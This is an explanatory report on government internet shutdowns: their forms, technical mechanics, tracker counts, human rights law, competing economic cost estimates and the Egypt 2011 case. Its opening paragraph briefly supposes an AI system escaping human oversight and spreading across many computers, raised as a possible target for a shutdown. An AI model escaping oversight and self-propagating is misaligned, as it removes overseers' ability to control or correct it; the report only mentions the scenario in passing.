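# Internet shutdowns as a response to harmful digital activity: precedents, costs and effectiveness

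## What an internet shutdown is and how often governments use one

An internet shutdown is a deliberate disruption of internet access or major communication platforms that an authority orders or causes for a population or an area. Governments have cut networks during protests, riots, wars, elections and school exams, and Russia has cut mobile internet as a defence against drones. Operators have also disconnected their own machines to keep malicious software from spreading. Some analysts now ask whether the same measure could stop an AI system that had escaped human oversight and spread across many computers. How much a shutdown can hinder its target depends on what the target needs the network for. Most of the evidence comes from shutdowns against people, who use the internet for particular purposes, such as passing on a rumour or agreeing on a meeting place.

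### Definitions and forms

The main monitoring groups share a definition from the #KeepItOn coalition, a campaign against shutdowns that about 70 organisations launched in 2016. The *KeepItOn Digital Pamphlet* (2018) from Access Now, the digital rights group that publishes the coalition's data, defines a shutdown as "an intentional disruption of internet or electronic communications" that makes them inaccessible or effectively unusable for a specific population or place, often to control the flow of information. *Internet shutdowns* (2022), a report by the United Nations human rights office (OHCHR), limits the term to measures taken by a government or on its behalf.

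A shutdown is deliberate, whereas an outage, as the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, uses the term, is an accidental loss of access caused by cable damage, storms, power failures or routing mistakes. Shutdowns are harder to distinguish from censorship. *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns* (Björksten, 2022) separates the two by the purpose of the blocked service. By that test, blocking WhatsApp is a shutdown because people use it to talk to each other, while blocking Wikipedia or a newspaper is censorship because those sites mainly publish information.

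Shutdowns take six main forms:

- A national cut disconnects a whole country. Tanzania's authorities imposed one on election day in October 2025, and it lasted five days and six hours according to the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* tracker.
- A regional cut covers a state, a district or a single town. In December 2025 the authorities in Rajasthan, India, suspended mobile and fixed connections in the town of Chomu for two days.
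- A mobile-only cut stops data on phones and leaves fixed lines running. The Indian state of Assam did this to the district of Baksa for 44 days in late 2025. Where only the affluent can afford a fixed line, OHCHR notes, such a cut amounts to a complete blackout for most people.
- Throttling slows connections until most services stop working. Rosson and Anthonio, in *Rising repression meets global resistance*, Access Now's report on 2025, describe how Togo throttled its internet from 9 am to midnight every day between 1 July and 5 September.
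- A platform block cuts access to particular services while the rest of the internet works. Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms on 4 September 2025 for failing to register with the government. Mass protests followed, the government lifted the block after four days, and the prime minister resigned soon afterwards.
- A whitelist reverses the platform block: a list of approved sites, services or users stays connected while everything else goes dark, as on Russia's mobile networks.

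*Shutdown Trends from 2019 to 2025* (2026), by the Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre, reports that 70.8% of recorded shutdowns lasted a day or less and that no national shutdown in that period lasted longer than 102 days. Many platform blocks also end quickly, but those still in force had been in place for a median of more than 900 days.

### How networks join up

The internet consists of many thousands of separately run networks called autonomous systems. One organisation, such as a phone company or a university, runs each system under a single routing policy. Every device online has a numerical address, and each autonomous system is responsible for blocks of these addresses. It uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses it can reach. The neighbours add themselves to the path and pass the announcement on, until networks on other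 continents have a route to a phone in Kathmandu.

If the operator withdraws the announcement, other networks delete the route, usually within minutes, and traffic can no longer reach the phone, even though every cable and mast still works. According to Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, a yearly survey by a website that reviews privacy software, operators can use this method to remove selected users or regions from the routing system while keeping government institutions online.

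The Domain Name System (DNS) is a directory that turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses. An operator can make a site seem not to exist by falsifying the results it returns, but the route to the site remains, so a user who consults a DNS server abroad may still get through.

Networks inside a country often link physically at an internet exchange point, a facility where they swap traffic, so that a message between two local customers need not travel abroad. Traffic between continents mostly runs through submarine cables, which come ashore at a small number of landing stations. Landlocked countries depend on their neighbours' cables. On 23 October 2025, during a disputed vote count, Cameroon lost part of its connectivity for 17 hours. The Central African Republic, which reaches the submarine cables through Cameroon, had disrupted service for 15 of those hours.

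Satellites in low orbit, such as those of the American company Starlink, bypass this arrangement because a household dish can exchange data directly with them. Governments that cannot control the satellites act against the dishes and their owners instead. Rosson and Anthonio counted 14 shutdowns of satellite internet in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024. Syria's communications ministry confiscated Starlink equipment that served more than 5,000 people. Chad suddenly demanded permit fees from two refugee camps that had no other internet service, which took the camps offline for three days.

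### From order to outage

A shutdown usually begins with a decision by a ministry, regulator, court, military command or local official. The order then goes to the companies that run the networks. Access Now observes that these companies nearly always comply because such orders can be legally binding. OHCHR notes that they also face less visible pressure from licence conditions, bans on telling customers what has happened and, in some cases, threats against staff and equipment.

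The company's engineers then carry out the cut, using a method that depends on what the authority wants to stop. For a full cut, they withdraw the BGP announcements and close the links to foreign carriers. For a mobile-only cut, they switch off the data service and can leave voice calls running. They can throttle traffic simply by forcing phones from 3G or 4G down to 2G, which the Internet Society puts at well under one megabit per second. Blocking a platform takes more skill. Engineers can falsify DNS answers or refuse traffic to the platform's addresses, although refusing traffic also blocks unrelated sites that share those addresses. They can also install deep packet inspection equipment, which examines the contents of passing traffic and discards whatever matches a given service.

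Engineers can carry out most shutdown methods by changing network settings, without cutting cables or powering down masts, and they restore service by changing the settings back. A researcher of African shutdowns, writing in TechCentral, names routing disruption and packet filtering as the two common strategies, and notes that the method used shows who is responsible for the shutdown.

How quickly a shutdown takes effect depends largely on how many companies must act. The Internet Society explains that where a country reaches the global internet through one state-controlled provider, that provider can remove its routes and drop its foreign connections almost immediately. Where many independent carriers have their own international links, each must receive the order, accept it and reconfigure its equipment. This could take several hours, and some traffic can still leave the country until the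 last carrier finishes. Uneven results are common even in states with strong control. Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre cite measurements of Russia's social media blocks, which show that each internet provider carries out the government's orders separately and that the blocks differ between networks.

Some authorities bypass the operators. Björksten points out that a government may distrust a phone company with headquarters abroad and prefer to use a power utility under its own control. In the early months of the Syrian uprising, the authorities often switched off the electricity grid in areas where people were about to protest. Physical damage can also cut connections. During Malawi's vote count in 2019, unknown people cut fibre-optic lines with an axe, and numerous providers lost their connections. These methods cut off every service and every user in the affected area, and severed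 cables must be repaired before service can return.

### The harms that governments cite

Officials justify shutdowns by citing public safety, national security, false news or exam integrity, and rarely use the term "harmful digital activity". OHCHR compiled the justifications for the 931 shutdowns that civil society groups recorded between 2016 and 2021. Governments cited public safety in 189 cases, national security in 150, and hate speech, disinformation or other illegal or harmful content in 132. In 228 cases nobody outside government knew the official reason.

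The reason a government gives for a shutdown often differs from the event that prompted it, so researchers record the two separately. According to Rosson and Anthonio, authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns of 2025, and those who did mostly cited national security or public safety. Governments also blame broken equipment. Cameroon's operators attributed the October 2025 disruption to a fault at a cable landing station, but Rosson and Anthonio infer tampering from the speed of the repair. That inference is plausible but weakly supported, since submarine cables have nearly 200 faults a year worldwide and some are quick to fix.

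The official phrases cover several kinds of target, which depend on the network to different degrees. Messaging apps carry rumours and incitement to an audience in minutes. Protesters need to bring people together and want the outside world to see what happens to them. Rebels need to coordinate, as do civilians trying to avoid the fighting. Exam cheats need only a channel that lasts as long as the exam. The case for a shutdown is weak even for exams, because cheats can use phone calls through hidden earpieces or Bluetooth links, which Internet Society and Conexion Segura y Libre point out work without the internet.

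Authorities have justified some shutdowns as a way to stop devices, such as drones and bombs, from using the network. They have defended local cuts as a way to prevent bombs from being detonated by mobile phone. Russia's government has said its mobile cuts counter drone attacks. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* disputes this because drones do not strictly need mobile internet and many of the cuts fell on areas without attacks.

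Of the reasons governments give for shutdowns, fighting cybercrime comes closest to treating the internet connection itself as the means of doing harm. In 2025 Thailand twice ordered cuts to internet, telephone and electricity supplies just across its border with Myanmar, where criminal groups run online fraud from guarded compounds. Rosson and Anthonio report that the compounds switched to Starlink and their own generators, and sold electricity to local residents at a steep markup. The compounds could afford other ways to get online, and much of the harm from the cuts fell on the residents.

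### How many shutdowns there are

Access Now and the #KeepItOn coalition documented 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the highest yearly total since their records began in 2016. Conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 cases in 14 countries. Protests and political instability accounted for 64, elections for 12 and exams for 11, with some overlap between protests and elections. Myanmar had the most cases (95), followed by India (65) and Pakistan (20). Seventy-five shutdowns in 33 countries were still in effect at the end of 2025, up from 54 in 26 countries a year earlier.

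The rise has not been steady. The coalition counted 221 shutdowns in 2019, according to the Internet Society's *Internet shutdowns in 2023*. Scoop's *Internet Shutdowns In 2021 Report* puts the count at 159 in 2020 and 182 in 2021. The count then rose to 201 in 2022, 289 in 2023 and 304 in 2024. The total for 2016 to 2021 was 931, which leaves roughly 370 for 2016 to 2018, or a little over 120 a year. Access Now's *#KeepItOn Data Dashboard* now lists 2,102 cases in all, because researchers keep adding older ones.

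These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Access Now's *KeepItOn data methodology* defines an "instance" as a disruption of more than an hour, or a series of disruptions that share the same circumstances, methods and perpetrators. The aim is to count decisions, so Iraq's 2025 exam shutdowns count as six instances, although they comprised 36 nationwide disruptions and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. A two-hour cut counts the same as one lasting eleven months. Researchers must also be able to attribute a disruption to someone, so the data has gaps where local monitors work in danger, as in Myanmar. China rarely appears because its permanent filtering makes sudden cuts less necessary.

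A shutdown that lasts several years is counted again in each of them, so the 75 that continued into 2026 will all be part of that year's total. The effect is clearest in platform blocks, which rose by 36, from 58 in 2023 to 94 in 2025, while the total for all shutdowns rose by only 24. If each block is one instance, other kinds of shutdown became slightly less frequent.

Two other trackers follow different rules and arrive at lower figures.

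| Tracker | Shutdowns in 2025 | What makes one entry | Platform blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access Now | 313 in 52 countries | One decision by an authority, with more than an hour of disruption | Yes, once for every year they last |
| Internet Society | 96 in 14 countries, as of January 2026 | A deliberate loss of access for a significant group of people | Only national blocks of a country's ten leading services |
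| Top10VPN | 212 in 28 countries | One major shutdown, with similar simultaneous cuts merged | Only for their first 365 days |

The Internet Society's *Pulse Shutdown Tracker Methodology* excludes disruptions caused by malicious activity, whereas Access Now includes cyberattacks and air strikes on power stations. The wider definition raises Access Now's count in a year when war was the main trigger. For exam-related shutdowns, the Internet Society has the higher count, with 59 in its audited data for 2025 against Access Now's 11. A gap of about that size would be expected if the Internet Society's researchers log each cut separately.

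Top10VPN counts shutdowns to estimate economic losses, so it leaves out those too small to register in its estimates. Access Now's list includes Jordan, which blocked messaging apps around exam centres for no more than 90 minutes at a time, but Top10VPN's does not. Shutdowns in Russia are hard to count by any method. Top10VPN recorded 57 there in 2025 after merging local cuts, and Access Now had catalogued 17 domestic ones. But one Russian monitoring group estimated more than 600 incidents in the summer alone, and Access Now itself cites indications of hundreds to thousands over the year.

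The long-term trend in the Internet Society's data also differs from the rise in Access Now's. Mitchell's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* counts 916 shutdowns in 61 countries, including 404 regional ones in India. India's lead is partly due to better records, since its Supreme Court has required the authorities to publish shutdown orders. Protest-related shutdowns in the dataset fell from a peak of 49 in 2019 to 23 in 2024, while exam-related ones rose from 17 to 85. Shutdowns may also spread between neighbouring countries. A country with no recorded shutdown had a 9.5% chance of its first in a given year if a bordering country had one the year before, and about a 1% chance otherwise. The calculation does not control for wars and crises that neighbours share, so imitation is only one possible explanation.

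### The human rights test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on freedom of communication, protects the right to seek, receive and impart information, but its third paragraph allows states to limit that right under certain conditions. In 2022, the UN human rights office (OHCHR) applied those conditions to internet shutdowns.

To meet the requirement of legality, a shutdown must be based on a public law precise enough for people to know what it allows. Many shutdowns fail this requirement because governments cite no law, or cite one that refers only to "public order" or "national security". Some states claim that articles 34 and 35 of the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms, authorize them to block communications. OHCHR responds that those articles remain subject to human rights law.

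To meet the necessity requirement, a shutdown must be needed to achieve a legitimate aim, such as national security or public order. The state bears the burden of proof. OHCHR doubts that shutdowns work, since violence spiked after many that governments had justified on safety grounds. But governments tend to cut the network when they already expect violence, so violence afterwards is weak evidence by itself that the shutdown failed.

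A shutdown is proportionate only if the harm is in keeping with the aim and no less intrusive measure would work. OHCHR's case is strongest on this test, because a shutdown affects everyone in the area, including people calling an ambulance or trying to warn others of danger. The office concludes that nothing can justify a blanket shutdown. It accepts that cutting a particular communications service may be justified, but only as a last resort, in the most exceptional circumstances and when no other means would be effective.

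For states that go ahead anyway, OHCHR lists six requirements. A shutdown must:

- rest on clear and public law;
- be necessary for a legitimate aim;
- be proportionate, and as narrow as possible in time, area and services;
- have prior authorisation from a court or another independent body;
- come with advance notice to the public and to operators;
- leave those it affects a way to seek redress.

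Courts have enforced some of these requirements. In 2020 the Community Court of Justice of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that a three-day shutdown in Togo in 2017 had violated freedom of expression, and it ordered compensation. Togo's government throttled the internet again five years after the judgment. Prior authorisation and advance notice are practical for shutdowns that officials plan weeks ahead, such as those during exams, but hard to provide in an emergency that unfolds in minutes. OHCHR sets out no separate procedure for emergencies.

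## How the economic cost of a shutdown is calculated

To judge whether a shutdown is proportionate, a court or ministry needs an estimate of the harm it does. Economic harm is the easiest part to quantify, but it can't be measured directly because nobody knows what the country would have produced with the network running. Researchers estimate it from gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Some assume that the part of GDP that comes from the internet disappears during the shutdown. Others start from statistics on how economies grow as internet use changes. Estimates for the same shutdown can differ by a factor of several hundred.

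### Multiplying output by a digital share

Many published figures descend from a formula in *Internet shutdowns cost countries $2.4 billion last year* (West, 2016), a study for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. For a complete national cut, the formula needs the country's annual GDP, the number of days without internet and the digital share, which is the percentage of GDP that comes from the internet economy:

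Direct loss = GDP × digital share × days ÷ 365

If an economy produces $400 billion a year and its digital share is 5%, its internet economy is worth $20 billion a year. An 88-day shutdown lasts 24% of a year, so the direct loss is about $4.8 billion.

West then adds a multiplier for losses in the rest of the economy, based on a 2009 estimate by John Quelch of Harvard Business School that each internet job supports about 1.54 jobs elsewhere. West therefore counts another $1.54 of indirect loss for every dollar of direct loss, which raises the total for the example to $12.2 billion. This step is weak because people whose jobs depend on internet companies in the long run do not stop producing on the day the network fails, and a ratio between jobs does not necessarily apply to output.

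The digital share matters just as much. West took most shares from the Boston Consulting Group's projections for 2016, which count spending and investment related to the internet. They range from 1.5% in Indonesia to 12.4% in the United Kingdom, with an average of 4.9% for developing countries. Consultants disagree even about a single country: McKinsey put the British share at 5.4% in 2011, less than half the other firm's figure. Here is the same 88-day cut with different shares:

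| Digital share | Direct loss | Loss with West's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (Indonesia's share) | $1.4 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 5% (the example) | $4.8 billion | $12.2 billion |
| 12.4% (the United Kingdom's share) | $12.0 billion | $30.4 billion |

West has five more formulas for narrower shutdowns, all with the same multiplier at the end:

- For a regional cut, multiply the direct loss by the share of the population that lives in the affected area. This treats a financial centre and a farming district of equal population as equally costly.
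- For a national mobile-only cut, multiply the direct loss by the number of mobile subscriptions as a percentage of the population. Many countries have more subscriptions than people, so unless the analyst caps the figure at 100%, a mobile-only cut comes out more expensive than a complete one.
- For a regional mobile-only cut, multiply by both percentages.
- For a national platform block, replace the digital share with 0.23%, an estimate by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh of what free services such as Google, Facebook, YouTube and WhatsApp added to American GDP in 2013.
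- For a regional platform block, multiply that result by the share of the population affected.

The 0.23% figure used for platform blocks is applied furthest beyond the evidence behind it. Morocco blocked internet calls on Skype, WhatsApp and similar apps for 182 days in 2016, and West puts the cost at $320 million. But the 0.23% is a US figure that covers search, video and social media as well as calls. National platform blocks account for $1.04 billion of West's $2.4 billion total for 81 shutdowns in 19 countries, compared with $295 million for complete national internet shutdowns.

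West calls the total conservative because it leaves out lost tax revenue, lower worker productivity, obstacles to business expansion and damage to investor and consumer confidence. Some of these would add to the loss, but tax revenue is part of the output that the formula already counts. The formula also overstates the loss by assuming that all digital activity stops and that nobody makes up for it afterwards.

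NetBlocks, a group that monitors internet disruptions, offers an online *Cost of Shutdown Tool* (COST) that lets anyone run this kind of calculation by choosing a country, a type of shutdown and a duration. NetBlocks calls the results "rough estimates". The tool uses West's method for most of the world and a model from CIPESA, an African research group on internet policy, for sub-Saharan Africa. According to *Measuring the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, Advocacy Assembly's guide for journalists and campaigners, the CIPESA model starts from the same direct loss, adds indirect costs such as lost investor confidence, and then adds a charge for the higher cost of capital in a country that investors now consider riskier. Both additions depend on the analyst's assumptions because there is little evidence for their size.

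NetBlocks also has to update the old figures in COST. In the last listed revision, in November 2021, it moved to GDP data for 2020 and raised the digital shares of the G20 countries by 10% for each year since publication. If that growth compounds for a decade, a 5% share becomes 13%, and the loss in the example rises from $4.8 billion to $12.5 billion before any multiplier. The uniform 10% rate is an assumption, although internet use has certainly grown. The tool had a campaigning purpose from the start. Alp Toker of NetBlocks told Trudeau, a writer for Index on Censorship, that arguments about free expression do not always have the impact they should, "but financial figures make authorities listen".

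### Estimating the loss from growth data

Deloitte's *The economic impact of disruptions to Internet connectivity* (2016), which Facebook commissioned, avoids the digital share. It starts from a study of 14 countries between 2005 and 2010, in which a doubling of mobile data use raised growth in GDP per person by 0.5 percentage points on average. The effect in individual countries ranged from 0.03 to 1.42 points. Deloitte assumes that losing all mobile data for a year would cost as much as doubling it had gained, and spreads that loss evenly over 365 days:

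Mobile loss per person per day = growth effect × GDP per person ÷ 365

Deloitte accounts for fixed lines by multiplying the mobile loss by about 1.4, because another study found that extra fixed lines raised growth 1.4 times as much as extra mobile lines. It then adjusts for how common fixed broadband is in the country. The report groups countries by the share of people online. It also compares its results with those of two other methods. One counts internet-related spending in the national accounts, much as West does, and the other uses the long-term effect of broadband access on GDP.

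| Connectivity | People online | Deloitte's loss per 10 million people per day | Spending method | Broadband access method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Over 79% | $23.6 million | $45 million | $75.2 million |
| Medium | 49–79% | $6.6 million | $7.1 million | $28.3 million |
| Low | Under 49% | $0.6 million | $2.2 million | $10.5 million |

In Deloitte's sample calculations, each day of a shutdown costs 1.9% of daily GDP in a highly connected country, 1% in a moderately connected one and 0.4% in a poorly connected one. At the 1% rate, the $400 billion economy would lose just under $1 billion in an 88-day shutdown, about a fifth of the direct loss under West's formula. However, Deloitte designed the rates for shutdowns of a few days and expects longer ones to do much more damage.

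The weakest assumption is that losing internet access lowers GDP by as much as gaining it raises GDP. A company that gets faster internet reorganises its work over several years, and it cannot return to paper overnight. On the other hand, growth figures reflect slow improvements that a single day offline does not undo. For that reason, Deloitte warns that its estimates may be an upper bound for very short shutdowns. But the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that includes Facebook, soon presented the estimate for highly connected countries as a minimum. In a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Report Reveals the Economic Costs of Internet Shutdowns*, it announced that such a country loses "at least 1.9%" of daily GDP.

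Estimates of the cost of throttling have the same problem. Deloitte estimates that halving connection speeds costs 0.15% of daily GDP, and assumes that losses rise in proportion to the reduction in speed. Under that assumption, even a 99% reduction would cost only 0.3%, although a connection that slow is useless for most work. Deloitte acknowledges that its estimates may be too low once speeds fall below what a service needs.

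Neither West nor Deloitte accounts for the reason for a shutdown. Governments cut networks during wars, riots and disputed elections, which can themselves harm the economy. NetLoss, an online calculator, is meant to separate that harm from the effect of the shutdown by using a two-stage regression (Internet Society, 2025). The first stage uses conflicts, elections and any shutdown in the previous 12 months to predict how long shutdowns last. The second relates GDP to the predicted duration, controlling for inflation, the age of the population, education and urbanisation.

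The method works only if elections and past shutdowns affect GDP solely by making a new shutdown more likely. That is doubtful, because investors may delay spending until an election is decided, and an earlier shutdown may have done lasting economic damage. Conflict is a larger problem. It is used to predict shutdowns in the first stage but is not among the listed controls in the second, so the estimated cost of a shutdown could include some of the harm from fighting.

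The regression yields a coefficient, which the calculator puts into this formula:

Loss = coefficient × 100 × GDP ÷ 365 × days × type share

The type share is the proportion of that year's shutdowns that were of the same type. In the Internet Society's example, India loses its internet completely for ten days in 2021. The coefficient is 0.0000085, GDP is $10.2 trillion and 35% of the year's shutdowns were national or regional cuts, which gives a loss of about $83 million. Multiplying by the type share is hard to justify for a single event, because the cost of a blackout does not fall when governments elsewhere block more apps. The example also measures GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower local prices and makes poorer economies look larger than at market exchange rates.

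With the same coefficient and type share, the $400 billion economy would lose about $29 million in 88 days. West's formula with the multiplier gives more than 400 times as much. Part of this gap is expected because the two methods measure different things. West's method counts a sale delayed from March to June as a loss, but the delay leaves the year's GDP unchanged and so should not register in a regression on annual data. NetLoss also uses the same coefficient regardless of how much a country depends on the internet, which may understate losses in highly digital economies. Unlike West's formula, NetLoss can also estimate effects on unemployment and foreign investment.

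### Top10VPN's yearly totals

Top10VPN estimates that shutdowns cost the world $19.7 billion in 2025. The estimate covers 212 major shutdowns in 28 countries, which lasted a total of 120,095 hours. Russia accounts for $11.9 billion of the cost. The website takes the duration and extent of each shutdown from monitoring groups and enters them into COST, so the total has all the weaknesses of West's formula and the tool's updated inputs.

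Top10VPN's *Government Internet Shutdowns Cost $24.6 Billion in 2022* describes two useful refinements. It bases the cost of a regional shutdown on the region's share of national output, whereas West uses population, and it scales the cost of a partial outage by the market share of the affected providers. Its hour totals need careful reading because, when a mobile shutdown and a platform block overlap in one country, Top10VPN counts the hours of both. The total for one year can therefore reach almost 14 years of disruption.

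| Year | Major shutdowns | Hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | 19,207 | $8.07 billion |
| 2020 | 93 | 27,165 | $4.01 billion |
| 2021 | 51 | 34,595 | $5.62 billion |
| 2022 | 114 | 46,788 | $24.61 billion |
| 2023 | 196 | 58,807 | $9.13 billion |
| 2024 | 167 | 70,451 | $7.69 billion |
| 2025 | 212 | 120,095 | $19.7 billion |

Total shutdown hours rise every year, but the estimated cost depends mostly on whether a large economy is among the countries affected. It also depends on the rule that platform blocks are counted for only 365 days, which assumes that users have moved to other services by then. Russia's blocks on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter produced most of the 2022 total, then dropped out of the figures in 2023 while remaining in force. Much of the fall in estimated cost between those years therefore came from the 365-day rule, not from Russians regaining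 access.

Top10VPN has also revised earlier totals upwards. Its total for 2021 was $5.5 billion in Business Insider's *Internet censorship cost the global economy $5.5 billion in 2021, report says* and is now $5.62 billion. Its total for 2022 was "nearly $24bn" in Computer Weekly's *Internet shutdowns cost global economy $24bn in 2022* and is now $24.61 billion. For 2023, Advocacy Assembly quotes $9.01 billion, and the total is now $9.13 billion. Top10VPN's website currently presents the new totals as the findings of the original reports. These changes of 1% to 3% are much smaller than the uncertainty in the formula, but comparisons between years should use figures from the same edition.

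The company has a commercial interest in the subject. It reviews virtual private networks (VPNs), which get around many platform blocks by sending a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere. Top10VPN's *Our Business Model* says that the site earns a commission when readers buy a subscription through its links, and lists 16 VPN brands that pay it. The page also says that the site's researchers work separately from its advertising team. Publicity about shutdowns can still bring customers to the site, and a large total attracts more publicity than a small one. Because the COST method is public, other researchers can at least check the arithmetic.

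VPNs also make the estimates less reliable, because the platform formula has no term for people who bypass a block and keep trading and talking. When Uganda restored its internet after the January 2026 election but kept social media blocked, demand for VPNs rose to more than 20 times its earlier level, according to Context (2026), a news site.

### Delay, substitution and lasting damage

Most of the formulas assume the same loss for every day offline. Top10VPN estimated that Uganda's complete shutdown that January cost $3.8 million a day for 101 hours, or $16 million in all. The first hours often cost less, because people can postpone a purchase or a bank transfer. Deloitte points out that it becomes harder to delay without loss as a shutdown continues.

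The cost of a shutdown also depends on its timing. An interruption of online messaging a few days before Mother's Day in 2016 cost some florists orders at one of their busiest times of the year, and they could not make up those sales after the holiday. The same interruption in a quiet month would have cost them less, but a formula that divides annual output by 365 assigns the same cost to every day.

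Substitution reduces the national loss and shifts some sales between regions. Shops can take cash, and customers of a company in a disconnected region can buy from a competitor elsewhere in the country. Those sales are not lost to the national economy, so a regional formula may overstate the national cost. Specialised suppliers are an exception. Deloitte cites a study of the American Midwest which estimated that a ten-day internet outage among makers of car parts would cost more than $65 million, with the heaviest losses towards the end, because factories can work from stock for a few days before they run short of components.

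Informal work is easy to miss because much of it barely appears in official statistics. Advocacy Assembly notes that established methods rely on indicators such as connection speed and online retail, whereas informal workers in many developing countries depend on mobile money and messaging apps to find jobs and receive payment. A street trader who loses three days' income may have no savings to cover it, yet the loss barely affects GDP. When it announced the COST tool, the Internet Society said that the CIPESA model accounts for informal economies, which the standard Brookings method does not do explicitly.

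Lost investment takes longer to appear. Repeated shutdowns make a country less predictable, so companies may build elsewhere or choose slower systems that work offline. The evidence for the size of this effect is indirect. Deloitte cites a study of more than 10,000 American companies in which doubling an index of policy uncertainty reduced quarterly investment rates by 8.7% on average. Nobody has established how much a shutdown raises this uncertainty, though a single shutdown for an exam presumably raises it less than a year of unannounced ones.

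### One day without internet worldwide

The same formula gives a first estimate for a global shutdown. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (April 2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for the year at market exchange rates, or $346 billion a day. West cites a digital share of about 6% for the United States. Applied to the whole world, that share gives a one-day direct loss of $20.8 billion, slightly more than Top10VPN's total for every shutdown of 2025. The multiplier raises the one-day loss to $52.7 billion.

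The American share is a crude choice, since the figure is more than ten years old and many economies are less digital. The average for developing countries, 4.9%, gives a direct loss of $17 billion, and the British share gives $43 billion. Deloitte's rate for highly connected countries, 1.9% of daily GDP, gives only $6.6 billion.

All these figures probably understate the loss, because they assume that the rest of the economy carries on as normal. A digital share measures the size of the internet sector but is a poor measure of how much other business depends on it. Turkey's share was 2.3% in West's data, yet Deloitte reports that Turkish customers made more than $200 billion of transactions through internet banking in one quarter of 2012. Such transactions pay wages and buy goods such as wholesale food, though they are not output themselves.

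In a national shutdown, foreign banks, suppliers and data centres still work, and some companies can move tasks abroad. A global shutdown would remove these options. Shops would struggle to take card payments, and many would soon run short of cash. Hauliers and ports would lose the systems they use to work out what to move and where. Such stoppages can spread widely. Deloitte gives an example unrelated to the internet, in which the closure of two General Motors parts plants shut down more than 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants.

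Electricity is the largest uncertainty, and none of the cost methods includes a term for it. Grid operators often control their equipment over private links, so losing the public internet would not necessarily cause a blackout. But where those links share cables or equipment with public networks, operators could become unable to monitor parts of the grid and also have trouble reaching their repair crews. A power failure would then stop the payment terminals and warehouses that were still working, and failures in payments and transport would slow the delivery of fuel for backup generators. Adding up separate losses for each sector would miss this interaction.

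If such failures stopped a fifth of world production for a day, the immediate loss would be $69 billion, more than three times the direct estimate. People could make up some of the lost work later, as they do after a public holiday, but spoiled food and ruined industrial batches would be permanent losses. A grid or port that had stopped might also need several days to return to normal.

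## Egypt 2011: does cutting the internet stop a protest?

Crowds began gathering in Cairo on 25 January 2011 to demand that President Hosni Mubarak resign after almost 30 years in power. Three days later, his government cut off the internet and mobile phone networks nationwide. The protests spread that same day, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February. The protests were already growing before the shutdown, so Egypt alone is weak evidence for the common conclusion that shutdowns backfire. Later studies from Africa and India give mixed results.

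### How Egypt went offline

The government could cut the country off by giving orders to a few companies. Egypt had few fibre-optic cables to the rest of the world. Cable owners in such countries typically work under strict government licences, according to Craig Labovitz of the network security company Arbor Networks, quoted in CircleID's *Egyptian Government Shuts Down Most Internet and Cell Services*. Vodafone, one of the mobile operators, said Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

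*Analysis of Country-wide Internet Outages Caused by Censorship*, by Dainotti, Squarcella and colleagues, reconstructs the cut from public records of BGP announcements. The steepest loss of connectivity came just after midnight Cairo time on 28 January.

| Time (GMT) | Egypt's routes in the global routing system |
|---|---|
| 27 January, 20:00 | 2,928 visible |
| 20:24 to 22:12 | 236 disappear in small groups |
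| 22:12 to about 22:32 | Roughly 2,500 disappear |
| 23:30 | 176 remain |
| 31 January, 20:46 | One surviving provider loses all 83 of its routes |
| 2 February, 09:29 | The first routes return |
| 09:56 | More than 2,500 are back |

*How Egypt shut down the internet* (Williams, 2011) named Noor Data Networks as the only one of ten providers that seemed largely unaffected on the first night. Dainotti and colleagues anonymise the providers, but the one whose 83 routes stayed up until 31 January served the Egyptian stock exchange and two large banks. Observers suspected that the government had spared it because of these customers. If so, the exemption covered less than four days of an outage that lasted almost five and a half.

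The University of California San Diego monitors a large block of unused internet addresses, which receives mostly stray traffic from infected machines. Conficker, a worm that looks for new victims by contacting addresses at random, kept sending such traffic from Egypt during the shutdown, though at a reduced rate. Some Egyptian networks were still online, and others could still send data but had lost the routes for receiving replies. A worm cannot complete a connection without replies, so Conficker could hardly have spread abroad from this second group.

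The shutdown disrupted a botnet more. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from a controller. This one began a worldwide scan on 31 January, and Dainotti and colleagues infer that its Egyptian machines joined only after 2 February because they could not receive the command earlier. The shutdown stopped software that still needed instructions from abroad, but software that already had its instructions kept running.

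The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, estimated that the shutdown cost $18 million a day, or about $90 million in total. According to AP's *Egypt internet clampdown cost $90 mln, OECD says* (2011), the estimate assumes that the blocked services made up 3–4% of Egypt's output. It therefore resembles the direct loss in West's formula, whose multiplier would raise it to about $229 million. CIPESA's *OECD Estimates Economic Impact of Shutting Down Internet And Mobile Phone Services* calls the $90 million a minimum because it leaves out losses in online trade, tourism and call centres. The uprising itself caused some of those losses, as it crippled tourism and crashed the stock market.

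### Hassanpour's study of Cairo

The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argued that the shutdown helped the protesters. His *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (2017) compares 25 January in Cairo, when the networks worked, with 28 January, when they did not. The evidence for the first day includes dozens of emails that organisers sent beforehand and a minute-by-minute account of events. Hassanpour measures dispersion, meaning the number of separate places where people protested, rather than turnout.

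Until the shutdown, the protests had stayed in and around Tahrir Square in central Cairo. On 28 January they broke out in eight parts of the city. The police could not cover them all, and Peter Bouckaert of Human Rights Watch described "too many protests in too many places". By early evening the government had called in the army, which refused to intervene.

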